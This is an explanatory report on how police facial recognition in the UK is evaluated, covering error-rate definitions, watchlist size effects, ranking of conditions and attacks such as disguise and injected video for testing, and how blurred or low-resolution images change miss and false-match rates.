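# Testing police facial recognition against poor images, disguise and deliberate attack

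## How police facial recognition works and how its errors are counted

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to identify people by comparing an image of an unknown person, the probe image, with stored images of known people, the reference images. The probe may come from a camera over a shopping street, a CCTV still or an officer's phone. Software that does well on sharp photographs of people facing the camera may do much worse on dark, blurred or distant faces, and some of the people police are looking for may try to avoid being recognised. Finding out how well a system copes with these problems requires tests with an agreed way of counting errors.

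### From a face in the street to an officer's decision

Suppose a woman walks past a police van with a camera on its roof. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, searches each video frame for faces and marks where hers is. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, defines a "zone of recognition" as the space in which a face is sharp and large enough for the software to use. It is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so the camera also films people the system has little chance of recognising.

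The software next aligns the face by finding landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions. Many systems also compute an image quality score, an automatic estimate of how useful the picture is, and discard faces that are too small, too blurred or turned too far away. Discarded faces never reach the comparison stage, and nobody gets an alert about them.

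A second network converts the aligned face into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce similar templates for images of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. Templates work only within one product. The College of Policing points out that a force that changes its algorithm has to recompute every reference template from the original images.

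The system then compares the woman's template with every template on the watchlist, the set of reference images for that deployment. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two templates *a* and *b*:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppliers may rescale comparison scores, so scores from different products do not share a scale. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, some live police systems use a match threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used 55 as its main threshold setting.

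If the woman's best score reaches the threshold, the system issues an alert. By then she will have appeared in many frames, possibly on two cameras. The Corsight software groups a run of consecutive frames into one "appearance" and logs the highest score. The laboratory then merged appearances from the same walk, so that each time a person passed the cameras counted as one "recognition opportunity".

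An alert is only a suggestion. An operator and an officer on the street compare the two pictures, allowing for things like glare or a hat, and the officer decides whether to approach the person. The College of Policing separates a false alert, which staff dismiss on looking at the pictures, from a confirmed false alert, which is discovered only after an officer has engaged with the person. Both are errors of the software. The officer also has to decide quickly, before the person walks on, so the College's *Key performance metrics* (2022) includes the time from a listed person passing the camera to the alert.

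### Live, retrospective and phone use

The case just described is live facial recognition (LFR). According to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026, and more are joining. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment from South Wales Police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) refers to an £11 million investment to triple the number of LFR vans. London's Metropolitan Police also piloted LFR cameras on lampposts in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 and planned to extend their use to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

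Police use retrospective facial recognition (RFR) after an event, starting from a stored image, often a CCTV still or a picture from social media. All forces in England and Wales use it, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. They search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. They ran 252,798 searches in 2024. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, and an operator checks it before anything goes to an investigator. The Scottish and Northern Irish forces use facial recognition only retrospectively.

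In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs one person with a phone and an app searches for that face. POST says the main purpose is to identify someone who cannot or will not say who they are. South Wales Police and Gwent Police already use the technology this way. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced a trial with 100 officers, which will last six months according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026), another campaign group, opposes the trial because people do not generally have to identify themselves to the police. Distance and framing are easier to control with a phone than with a street camera, though the person may not cooperate.

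### Two error rates

A search is mated if the person in the probe image also has a reference image in the database, and non-mated if not. In live use every recognition opportunity counts as one search. The two standard measures are the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

TPIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches

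FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone at all ÷ all non-mated searches

Here N is the number of reference images, T is the match threshold and R is the number of candidates the system may return (1 in live use). The share of listed people the system misses is 1 − TPIR.

Raising the threshold lowers both TPIR and FPIR. When the National Physical Laboratory raised Corsight's threshold from 45 to 63, TPIR fell from 94% to 83% and false alerts fell from 48 to zero. A supplier can therefore improve either rate by changing the threshold, but the other will get worse. If the threshold is low enough for every comparison to pass, FPIR is 100%.

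"98% accurate" is therefore meaningless by itself. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* uses 98% as its example of a single figure that cannot describe accuracy. If 98% is the TPIR, the number of false alerts is unknown. If it is the share of unlisted people the system correctly ignores, the FPIR is 2%, and a crowd of 30,000 will produce about 600 false alerts. If it is the share of alerts that were correct, the number of listed people who passed without an alert is unknown. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* gives a figure of this kind for the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, where 96 of 98 alerts were correct. If it is the share of all passers-by the system handled correctly, a system that never produces an alert could score higher: with 20 listed people in a crowd of 30,000, it would be correct for about 99.9% of them.

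Even the two proper rates depend on who is counted in the denominator. The College of Policing divides false alerts by everyone who passes, while the National Physical Laboratory divides them by only the people who are not on the watchlist. This difference hardly matters when listed people are a tiny fraction of the crowd. The definition of a recognition opportunity matters more. The laboratory's definition covers people who move through the zone "facing towards" the camera, and it told its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. A person who keeps their head down can therefore go uncounted. The College of Policing instead includes looking down among the personal factors that affect a system's performance. The choice of definition is decisive for a test of evasion, because successful evasion may never count as an error under the laboratory's definition.

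Retrospective searches can be run with or without a similarity threshold. Patrick Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". In an investigation, the system returns, say, the eight most similar faces, and a person reviews them. Every non-mated search therefore returns somebody, so FPIR is necessarily 100% and the reviewer must reject all the wrong candidates. In identification, the list may be shorter or empty. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) expects an accurate retrospective system to include the right person among the candidates, preferably in first place, and to return nobody above the threshold when the person is not in the database.

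### How the size of the watchlist changes the false alert rate

One sufficiently similar stranger on the watchlist is enough for a false alert, so every added image is another chance of error. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the arithmetic. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the probability that one comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, the probability that none of them reaches it is (1 − FMR)^N. Hence

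FPIR(N, T) = 1 − (1 − FMR(T))^N ≈ N × FMR(T)

where the approximation holds as long as N × FMR is far below 1. Making the list c times as long then gives the scaling rule

FPIR(cN, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

The National Physical Laboratory used this rule. It ran Corsight against 180,000 images, measured an FPIR of 0.17% at threshold 55, and divided by ten to predict a rate of about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000. It assumed TPIR would stay the same, which is reasonable because a listed person's score against their own photograph does not depend on who else is on the list.

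The short rule fails once the rates stop being small. If a threshold gives 1 false alert in 6,000 on a watchlist of 16,500 images, the short rule predicts a false alert rate of 17% on a database of 16.5 million, close to the 15% from the full formula. On a database ten times larger again, the short rule gives an impossible 167%, while the full formula gives 81%. A threshold that suits a street deployment can therefore be far too lenient for a search of a national database.

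NIST warns that a significant minority of algorithms do not treat a search as N separate comparisons, and that some of these hold FPIR constant however long the list is. Only a test at the intended list size is adequate for these algorithms. According to College of Policing guidance, watchlist size affects the number of false alerts less than crowd size does. That would fit such algorithms, but under the scaling rule the two matter equally, since doubling either one doubles the false alerts.

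The other complication is who is on the list. False match rates differ between demographic groups, so NIST also gives a version for a person from group i:

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

Here n_j is the number of reference images from group j, and FMR_ij is the false match rate between groups i and j. Two watchlists of equal length can therefore give the same passer-by quite different chances of a false alert.

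### What share of alerts are right

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Neither TPIR nor FPIR answers that, because the answer also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. If L listed and U unlisted people each pass once, then on average

share of alerts that are right = (L × TPIR) / (L × TPIR + U × FPIR)

In an invented example, a system with a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 1 in 6,000 scans a crowd of 30,000 that includes 20 listed people. The FPIR is realistic because it matches an earlier National Physical Laboratory estimate for the Metropolitan Police, cited in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. Suppose that poor light then cuts TPIR to 50% and, for simplicity, that FPIR does not change.

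| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Listed people missed | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, TPIR 90% | 18 | 5 | 2 | 78% |
| Poor light, TPIR 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 67% |

The share of alerts that are correct falls by only 11 percentage points, while the number of missed people goes up fivefold. Officers at the scene see the alerts but not the misses, so a force that watches only its alerts could easily overlook the increase in misses. The College of Policing accepts that a force can measure the rate of correct recognition only by sending known people, such as its own staff, past the camera.

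The number of listed people in the crowd has an even stronger effect. With the same software in good light, about 97% of alerts would be right if the crowd included 200 listed people instead of 20, and about 26% if it included only 2. The false alert rate also matters. The College of Policing suggests that it should be 1 in 1,000 or lower in most scenarios, and a system at that limit would produce 30 wrong alerts and 18 right ones in this crowd.

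In 2024–25, 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were false. Those ten errors amount to about 0.5% of alerts, or 0.0003% when expressed as the false positive rate that POST reports. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a railway police trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The trial's false alert rate was very low, but these counts don't show whether hardly any people on the watchlist came past or the system missed those who did.

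### What a test with no errors can prove

Good systems make few false alerts, so a test may well record none. This does not put the true rate at zero. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a test of n trials would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. For example, if 100 attempts to fool a system all fail, attackers might still succeed up to 3% of the time. To support a claim of fewer than 1 false alert in 6,000, a test needs 18,000 trials without a false alert. The rule applies only when there are no errors, and a single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

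The trials in real tests tend not to be independent. At threshold 63, with 180,000 images on the watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false alerts in 3,988 recognition opportunities. If those opportunities were independent, the upper bound on the false alert rate would be 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300. But they came from only 401 volunteers, most of whom walked past about ten times, and someone who resembles a listed stranger on one walk will probably do so on the next. At threshold 55, for example, three people caused all seven false alerts. If each volunteer counts as a single trial, the bound rises to 3/401, or about 1 in 130. The defensible figure lies somewhere between the two, and recruiting more people would tighten it far more than asking the same people to walk past again.

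## Deciding which conditions and attacks a test must cover

An evaluator cannot cover everything, because each condition needs enough people and searches of its own. To choose, the evaluator can list what could go wrong in the planned use and rank these problems by how often they are likely to happen and how much harm they would do.

The supplier's documents are a good place to start. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international standard, requires suppliers of systems that identify passers-by to document the intended purpose, the operating assumptions and limitations, and the image quality the system needs. Any mismatch between these and the planned use belongs on the list of conditions to test.

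A test should also cover conditions that earlier tests left out. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight on video from five street deployments in 2022, all on bright, sunny days. The volunteers walked normally, some in sunhats and sunglasses, and their reference photographs were new and met the police standard for mugshots. Even so, TPIR at threshold 55 ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the site and date. A buyer still has no figure for a winter evening, a ten-year-old custody photograph or a deliberate disguise.

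### Ordinary conditions and deliberate acts

Ordinary conditions such as dim light, distance, motion blur, a turned head, video compression and ageing since the reference photograph make recognition harder without anyone intending it. Lawful face coverings also count as ordinary conditions. According to POST, people may cover their faces near live cameras unless a "section 60AA order" is in force, which police impose when they believe someone is wearing an item as a disguise.

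People who try to defeat the system have different aims. A concealer is in the database and tries not to be recognised, while an impostor tries to be recognised as someone else. An insider or intruder with access to police systems can alter the data so that the system misses a person or names the wrong one.

A scarf over the mouth can be ordinary clothing or deliberate concealment. In Romford in 2019, a man covered his face as he walked past a Metropolitan Police trial, and officers stopped him. He was given a £90 public order fine, which a campaigner who was there said was for swearing. He said he didn't want his face shown on anything (Police Professional, *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*). The force told The Independent that he had been acting suspiciously and that officers were to "use their judgment" about people who avoid the cameras (*Police stop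 people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*). He would count as a concealer in the sense used here only if he was on the watchlist.

A scarf looks the same on camera whatever the wearer's motive. But someone trying to avoid recognition can look for the covering that works best, while most people wear whatever suits the weather. An evaluator should therefore test common coverings as people normally wear them and report the average result. For people trying to avoid recognition, the evaluator should also report the most successful disguise.

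Deliberate acts also differ in the access and knowledge they require. A concealer needs only their own face, and often knows where the cameras are because police are expected to announce live deployments. An impostor needs pictures of the other person and a way to copy the face. According to Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a generic silicone mask costs about €25 and a mask of a particular person around $3,000. Altering a watchlist requires a login or a break-in, and some attacks on the neural network require detailed knowledge of it.

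Hiding one's identity is also easier than impersonating someone. Someone hiding can make any change that lowers the comparison score below the match threshold, whereas an impostor has to raise the score above the threshold against a particular person's photograph.

### Where each problem enters the system

The same condition or attack can call for a different kind of test depending on where it enters. There are five places to check:

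- **The face.** Age, pose and coverings change what the camera can see. Deliberate changes include masks, heavy make-up and a lowered head.
- **The camera.** Darkness, glare, distance and poor focus spoil the picture. An attacker can hold up a photograph or a screen instead of a face.
- **The video link.** Compression removes detail and a weak connection loses frames. In an injection attack, someone feeds recorded or artificial video into the system in place of the camera's own.
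- **The reference images.** Custody photographs may be old or of low resolution, and someone with access could swap or delete them.
- **The software.** An update or a wrong setting can change the results, and so can a tampered program.

Europol divides attacks more finely, into eight attack points, and only one of these, the sensor, lies outside the digital system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the framework standard for presentation attack detection (PAD), covers only attacks at the capture device. A separate draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), covers injection. A product that passes a PAD test may therefore never have been tested against injected video.

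A reference image can also be misleading from the start if it is a morph, a blend of two people's faces that can match both of them. Police take custody photographs themselves, so morphs are unlikely among them. However, POST reports that forces have also searched the passport database, and in several countries applicants supply their own passport photographs.

The record attached to an image can also be wrong. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) found that the system had flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. An accuracy test would count those alerts as correct, so testers need to check the age of watchlist records separately.

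### The likely error and who bears the harm

| Police use | Condition or attack | Likely error | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | Poor light, blur or a dense crowd | No face found, or a miss | People at risk from the wanted person; a missing person whom police are seeking |
| LFR | Passer-by resembles a listed person | False match | The passer-by; the listed person, whom the system logs in the wrong place |
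| LFR | Lawful hat, scarf or mask | No face found, or a miss | People at risk from a listed wearer; any wearer whom officers treat as suspicious |
| LFR | Concealer in a disguise | No face found, or a miss | People at risk from the concealer |
| LFR | Altered watchlist | Miss or false match | People at risk from a deleted person; anyone whose photograph replaces another |
| RFR | Small, blurred or compressed still | Miss or false match | The victim of the crime; an innocent person on the candidate list |
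| RFR | Old reference photograph | Miss | The victim of the crime |
| RFR | Forged still | False match | The person whose face it shows |
| Phone | Glare, injury or a turned head | No face found, or a miss | A person who cannot say who they are |
| Phone | Impostor with a copied face | False match | The person whose identity the impostor takes |

False matches have caused well-documented harm. Thames Valley Police ran a search using footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and the software returned a 26-year-old man who lived 100 miles away in Southampton. Police held him for nearly 10 hours, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He said the man in the footage was noticeably younger. Starkey (2026) reported in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach' as facial recognition cameras wrongfully identifies 59-year-old* that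 police handcuffed a 59-year-old man over a furniture theft after a live alert in London, and that magistrates later acquitted him.

This harm may fall unevenly. In a study of live facial recognition in Essex, four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. If errors were independent and fell at random across the sample, at least four of the six misidentified people would be Black about 4% of the time. This suggests a racial difference, but six errors are too few to measure its size. The list of test conditions should therefore include the demographic makeup of the crowd and the watchlist, along with light and distance.

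### Why a passer-by differs from a phone or border-gate user

The ISO/IEC standard on identifying passers-by calls someone a "passive capture subject" if a system can capture their biometric data without any deliberate action on their part. Such people often don't know about the capture and cannot prevent it. Most are of no interest to the police. SC Media reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during the Croydon pilot and police made 173 arrests, roughly one for every 2,700 people.

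Someone who unlocks a phone or uses a border gate wants to be recognised, so they stand close, face the camera and try again if it fails. The system can also prompt them to blink or turn their head to show that a live person is present. If recognition still fails, the phone stays locked or the traveller goes to a border officer, so a bad image does not help an impostor. In the street, a person whom the system fails to recognise walks on, so a bad image helps someone trying to avoid recognition.

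Spoofing research has concentrated on impostors largely because breaking into a phone or a bank account requires passing as its owner. Europol notes that evaluators tend to consider only attackers who impersonate enrolled people, although concealers, who try to avoid being recognised, matter just as much in policing. If few impostors get past a phone or gate, a police buyer should not take that as evidence of how well a system handles concealers in the street.

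Facial recognition on a police officer's phone falls in between. The person being photographed may not cooperate, but the officer can take a second picture and has a good chance of noticing a mask.

### What is known about real attempts

People use realistic masks to commit crimes. Europol reports that in 2010 a young man disguised as an elderly one got through border security in Hong Kong and boarded a flight to Canada, on which a flight attendant noticed his youthful hands. Lu's *China burglar in hyper-real silicone old-man mask* describes a burglar who wore a silicone mask of an old man and whom police caught within 24 hours. These cases show that masks can be good enough to pass in public, but neither shows that the mask defeated facial recognition software or that its wearer was trying to.

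Evidence of altered images comes mainly from identity documents. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that people, rather than software, discovered most of the known morphing cases. Some agencies had also recorded over a hundred cases of other image manipulation. POST cites a 2023 Alan Turing Institute report warning that police facial recognition is not invulnerable to cyber threats, but this warning does not describe a recorded attack.

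Nobody knows how often people try to defeat police systems. Europol found no good statistics, because agencies classify attacks differently and have no common way to report them. It also says that most of the weaknesses described in the academic literature have so far been shown only in the laboratory.

The small number of recorded attacks could mean that attacks are rare, but the record would look much the same if they were common and successful. Someone who hides their identity and walks past a police van without triggering an alert leaves no trace, and the cases that reach the news are mostly those where someone got caught. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rate concealment as unlikely just because few cases are on record.

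### Ranking the list

A simple score multiplies three estimates:

score = people exposed × chance of error × harm weight

The evaluator has to guess the chance of error from earlier tests, since the new test is meant to measure it. The weights are judgements about harm, and the evaluator should publish them and discuss them with people outside the police. In the example below, a mistaken stop or a missed wanted person has a weight of 1, a missed person who is especially dangerous has a weight of 3, and a wrongful arrest with hours in custody has a weight of 10.

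Suppose again that an LFR van scans 30,000 people, 20 of them on the watchlist, and that half of the listed people pass after dusk. The numbers are invented, except for the false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 and the assumption that officers stop about half of the people wrongly flagged. That assumption roughly fits Fussey and Murray's observations, in which officers dismissed 16 of 42 alerts as not credible and tried to stop 26 people. They lost four of them in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they checked were the wrong person.

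| LFR van: condition or attack | Expected errors per deployment | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light after dusk | 10 × 40% = 4 misses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Passer-by resembles a listed person | 30,000 ÷ 6,000 × 50% = 2.5 mistaken stops | 1 | 2.5 |
| Concealer in a disguise | 1 × 80% = 0.8 misses | 3 | 2.4 |
| Head turned, or crowd in the way | 5 × 40% = 2 misses | 1 | 2.0 |
| Lawful face covering | 4 × 40% = 1.6 misses | 1 | 1.6 |
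| Insider deletes a watchlist entry | 0.001 misses | 3 | 0.003 |
| Impostor sets off an alert | 0.001 × 50% = 0.0005 mistaken stops | 1 | 0.0005 |

The order of the first five rows changes easily. If the crowd contains three concealers instead of one, their score rises to 7.2 and they move to the top. If a mistaken stop has a weight of 3, resemblance moves to the top with 7.5. A higher weight is easy to defend, because the National Physical Laboratory considers false alerts generally more concerning than misses for the person affected. All five rows belong in the test, since plausible changes to the guesses could put several of them first.

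Suppose, again with invented numbers, that police run 1,000 searches using CCTV stills and the person is in the database in half of them.

| CCTV still: condition or attack | Expected errors per 1,000 searches | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, blurred or compressed still | 250 × 40% = 100 misses | 1 | 100 |
| Person not in the database, and staff accept a lookalike | 500 × 1% = 5 wrongful arrests | 10 | 50 |
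| Offender covers their face | 50 × 80% = 40 misses | 1 | 40 |
| Reference photograph over ten years old | 100 × 20% = 20 misses | 1 | 20 |
| Forged still | 1 × 20% = 0.2 wrongful arrests | 10 | 2 |
| Someone has altered the reference image | 0.1 × 50% = 0.05 misses | 1 | 0.05 |

If staff accepted a lookalike in 3% of those searches instead of 1%, that row would score 150 and rank first. A test of retrospective search therefore has to include the people who review the candidates, and some of the poor-quality stills should show people who are not in the database.

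The low-scoring rows still need attention, but a street trial is a poor way to study a deleted watchlist entry. Checking access logs and hiring security testers to attempt a break-in would reveal more. Rare problems also add up in a national system. Police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the national database, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, so a fault that affects one search in 10,000 would occur two or three times a month.

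## Measuring how far poor images lower accuracy

A test on clear photographs shows how software performs at its best. To measure how much worse it does on a dark or blurred still, an evaluator can degrade clear images by known amounts, search with them and count the errors at each level. These tests consistently show that poor images cause more misses, but their results conflict on whether poor images also cause more false matches, the error that puts innocent people at risk of arrest.

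### What a poor image does to a template

A neural network will compute a template from almost any picture, even one that retains hardly anything of the face. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, so the edge of an eyelid merges into the skin. Low resolution has much the same effect. If only six pixels separate the eyes, each pixel covers about a centimetre of face, and enlarging the picture doesn't bring the detail back. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail. In compressed video, most frames record only the changes since an earlier frame, so an error in one frame can carry over into the next.

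Poor light squeezes pixel values together. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, simulated it with a formula for each pixel, whose value lies between 0 (black) and 255 (white):

new value = min(255, |α × old value + β|)

Here α controls contrast and β controls brightness. With α = 1 and β = 100, pixels with values of 160 and 230 both become 255, and the difference between them cannot be recovered. In a dark picture the pixel values are all close to zero, and the camera's random noise can be larger than the differences needed to recognise a face.

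A turned head hides one side of the face and changes the apparent distances between features, while a scarf or hat covers some features. Networks learn to tolerate some of this variation. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, calls the range of conditions in which recognition works the "capture envelope".

A simplified model shows what happens to comparison scores outside that range. Suppose a clear picture gives a template u that depends only on the person, and blur pulls every template towards the same direction d, the network's response to blurred faces in general. The template of a blurred picture is then

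t = √(1 − w) × u + √w × d

where w runs from 0 for a clear picture to 1 for a picture with no trace of the person left. All vectors have length 1, and d is at right angles to every u. If s is the score that clear pictures of two strangers would get, here 0.1, the cosine scores are as follows.

| Comparison | Score | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred probe, same person's clear reference | √(1 − w) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
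| Blurred probe, stranger's clear reference | √(1 − w) × s | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Blurred probe, stranger's equally blurred reference | (1 − w) × s + w | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

At a threshold of 0.5, heavy blur makes the system miss the right person. A blurred image becomes slightly less likely to match a stranger's clear reference photograph, but starts to match strangers' photographs that are equally blurred. Real templates follow this pattern less neatly, but the model helps explain why experiments on false matches seem to conflict.

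### What happens at a fixed threshold

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how quickly misses increase as image quality falls. They took mugshots of Black men from a research collection and searched for 2,123 of them in databases of 2,500 to 12,926 people, with one to four photographs per person. Each probe image came in four versions: the original, a moderately blurred one, one reduced to 18 × 18 pixels (about six pixels between the eyes) and one reduced to 14 × 14 (about five). The reference images stayed clear.

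The researchers set a threshold of 0.495, which made the two error rates equal on the original images, and used it for all the other images. They also used the correct answers to work out the best threshold for each image quality. No police force could do that, but it shows the best that any threshold could achieve. The table gives their results for the database of 12,926 people with two photographs each. "Accepted" is the share of mated searches in which the system decided that the man was in the database, whether or not it named the right man.

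| Probe image | Fixed threshold: accepted | FPIR | Re-tuned threshold: accepted | FPIR | Consensus: accepted | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Moderate blur | 33.0% | 0% | 91.1% | 9.0% | 86.3% | 2.7% |
| Six pixels between the eyes | 33.0% | 0% | 89.5% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| Five pixels between the eyes | 0.9% | 0% | 64.4% | 34.9% | 33.0% | 1.6% |

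At the fixed threshold, searches with five-pixel faces produced no false matches and almost no correct ones. At six pixels, the system accepted 23% of enrolled men with one reference photograph each and 44% of those with four.

Re-tuning the threshold helps show whether accuracy fell because the threshold was wrong for poor images or because the images had lost information. At six pixels, lowering the threshold from 0.495 to 0.373 raised acceptance from 33% to almost 90%, so the templates still held most of the information and the original threshold was too high. At five pixels, even the best threshold missed more than a third of enrolled men and accepted more than a third of the others, because much of the information was gone.

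As a remedy, Pangelinan and colleagues propose dropping the threshold. They ran each search with ten versions of an open-source network, AdaFace, that differ only in their random starting values. The system accepts a match only if all ten rank the same person first. If the man being searched for is in the database, all ten should find him, and if he isn't, each is likely to pick a different lookalike. With the original images, the ten networks between them ranked one person first in a typical mated search and about four different people in a non-mated one.

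Suppose police search for 1,000 faces at the five-pixel level, and half are in the database. The re-tuned threshold would give nearly 500 leads, and about half would name the wrong person, because even when it accepted a search for an enrolled man, the name was right only 66–84% of the time, depending on the database. Consensus would give about 173 leads, of which 10 to 13 would be wrong. But it would also give fewer correct leads, roughly 160 compared with the threshold's 210 to 270, so an investigator with time to check many leads might prefer the threshold.

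The number of networks also affects the trade-off between accepting enrolled people and avoiding false positives. With one photograph per person and five-pixel faces, two networks accepted 52% of enrolled men at an FPIR of 25%, while ten accepted 28% at an FPIR of 2%.

Consensus is a poor choice for clear images. An FPIR of 6.1% would mean about 1,800 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000, so the method could suit only retrospective searches. A national database also contains far more lookalikes than the largest test set, which had 51,704 photographs, and ten similar networks might agree on one of them by chance. The researchers raise this possibility but have not tested networks with different designs or training data.

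### When false matches rise

The synthetic-face experiment by Cuellar and colleagues also found fewer false matches on most kinds of poor image. They generated 50,000 faces using StyleGAN3 and labelled them by race and sex using FairFace. They drew a database of 167 of these faces, roughly in line with the US population, and searched it with 167 other images, 83 of which had a counterpart in the database. They repeated this 256 times and changed one factor at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution. They used the ArcFace recognition network at the threshold its developers recommend.

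Misses rose as image quality fell, most steeply with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and generally became rarer as the images got worse, although low contrast and high brightness could produce many of them. The highest miss rates were about 20 times the highest false match rates. According to the paper's discussion section, both error rates increase as images degrade, but this contradicts the error curves described in its results section, which are better evidence.

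These miss rates are probably too low. Each synthetic person has only one base picture, so the probe is a degraded copy of the reference, with no ageing or change of expression. The false match rates don't apply to police use either, since the Police National Database is about 100,000 times larger than a database of 167 faces. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that facial recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions. But the error rates they compare with those of fingerprint and firearm comparison, 0.0001% for false positives and 0.06% for misses, can't support that conclusion because they come from high-quality photographs.

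Other evidence suggests the opposite. Grother shows a 32 × 24 pixel face receiving a high similarity score against a different person's 142 × 142 pixel face, and reports that false matches and misses both rise as the head turns. Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) exceeded 20% when the probe images, the reference images or both were poor.

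The quality of the reference images probably explains part of the conflict. The references were clear in the two experiments where false matches mostly fell, and the simplified model predicts a fall in that case. A buyer whose watchlist consists of good custody photographs should therefore expect blurred probes to cause mainly misses at a fixed threshold. If the list includes CCTV stills or old low-resolution photographs, a test needs to cover pairs in which both images are poor.

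Staff can also bring false matches back by lowering the threshold. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's search tool, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the operator can then repeat it at 42, which returns two leads. In the table, lowering the threshold to its re-tuned value raises FPIR for five-pixel faces from zero to 35%.

### Results by type of image

NIST tests algorithms on several types of image. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists searches that pair mugshots with other mugshots, webcam pictures and profile views in databases of 1.6 million people. It also lists mugshot-only searches in a database of 12 million. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the webcam pictures as medium quality, with flaws in pose, cropping and exposure.

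One of the best algorithms, from the supplier Idemia, scored 99.88% on 12 million mugshots in early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. For profile views, ROC (2024), another supplier, reports that several algorithms put the right person first about 95% of the time among 1.6 million. The miss rate is about 40 times as high for profile views, even with a smaller database, though this ratio is rough because the figures come from different algorithms.

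The best algorithm for one type of image may not be the best for another. In the 2023 results, CloudWalk led on profile views and SenseTime on webcam pictures. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's scenarios, but a buyer can't tell from a ranking how many more people the algorithm misses when the pictures get worse. The buyer should ask for the error rates on every type of image for the exact algorithm on offer.

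They should also ask whether a success required a score above a threshold. Many of these tests count a search as successful if the right person comes first, however low the score. NIST's 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to tell true matches from false ones. A good rank-based result for retrospective searches can therefore be a poor guide to live use.

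Some difficult photographs have become much easier for algorithms to match. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms in 2026. Searches using photographs of him in full profile, in shadow and with his head tilted by 55 degrees all returned the portrait in first place with a high score. The test covered only one person, and Grother lists very poor image quality among the remaining causes of error, along with injury, long-term ageing and the faces of children. One Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the reference photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

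In 2017, NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* found that facial recognition was much more difficult with footage of people who weren't cooperating than with portrait photographs, but the algorithms it tested dated from 2015. NIST says a newer round adds outdoor scenes, steep camera angles and distances of 300 metres or more. Developers received report cards from its first phase in July 2024, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). ROC wants this footage to become part of the regular benchmark, which would let buyers compare an algorithm's performance on mugshots and video.

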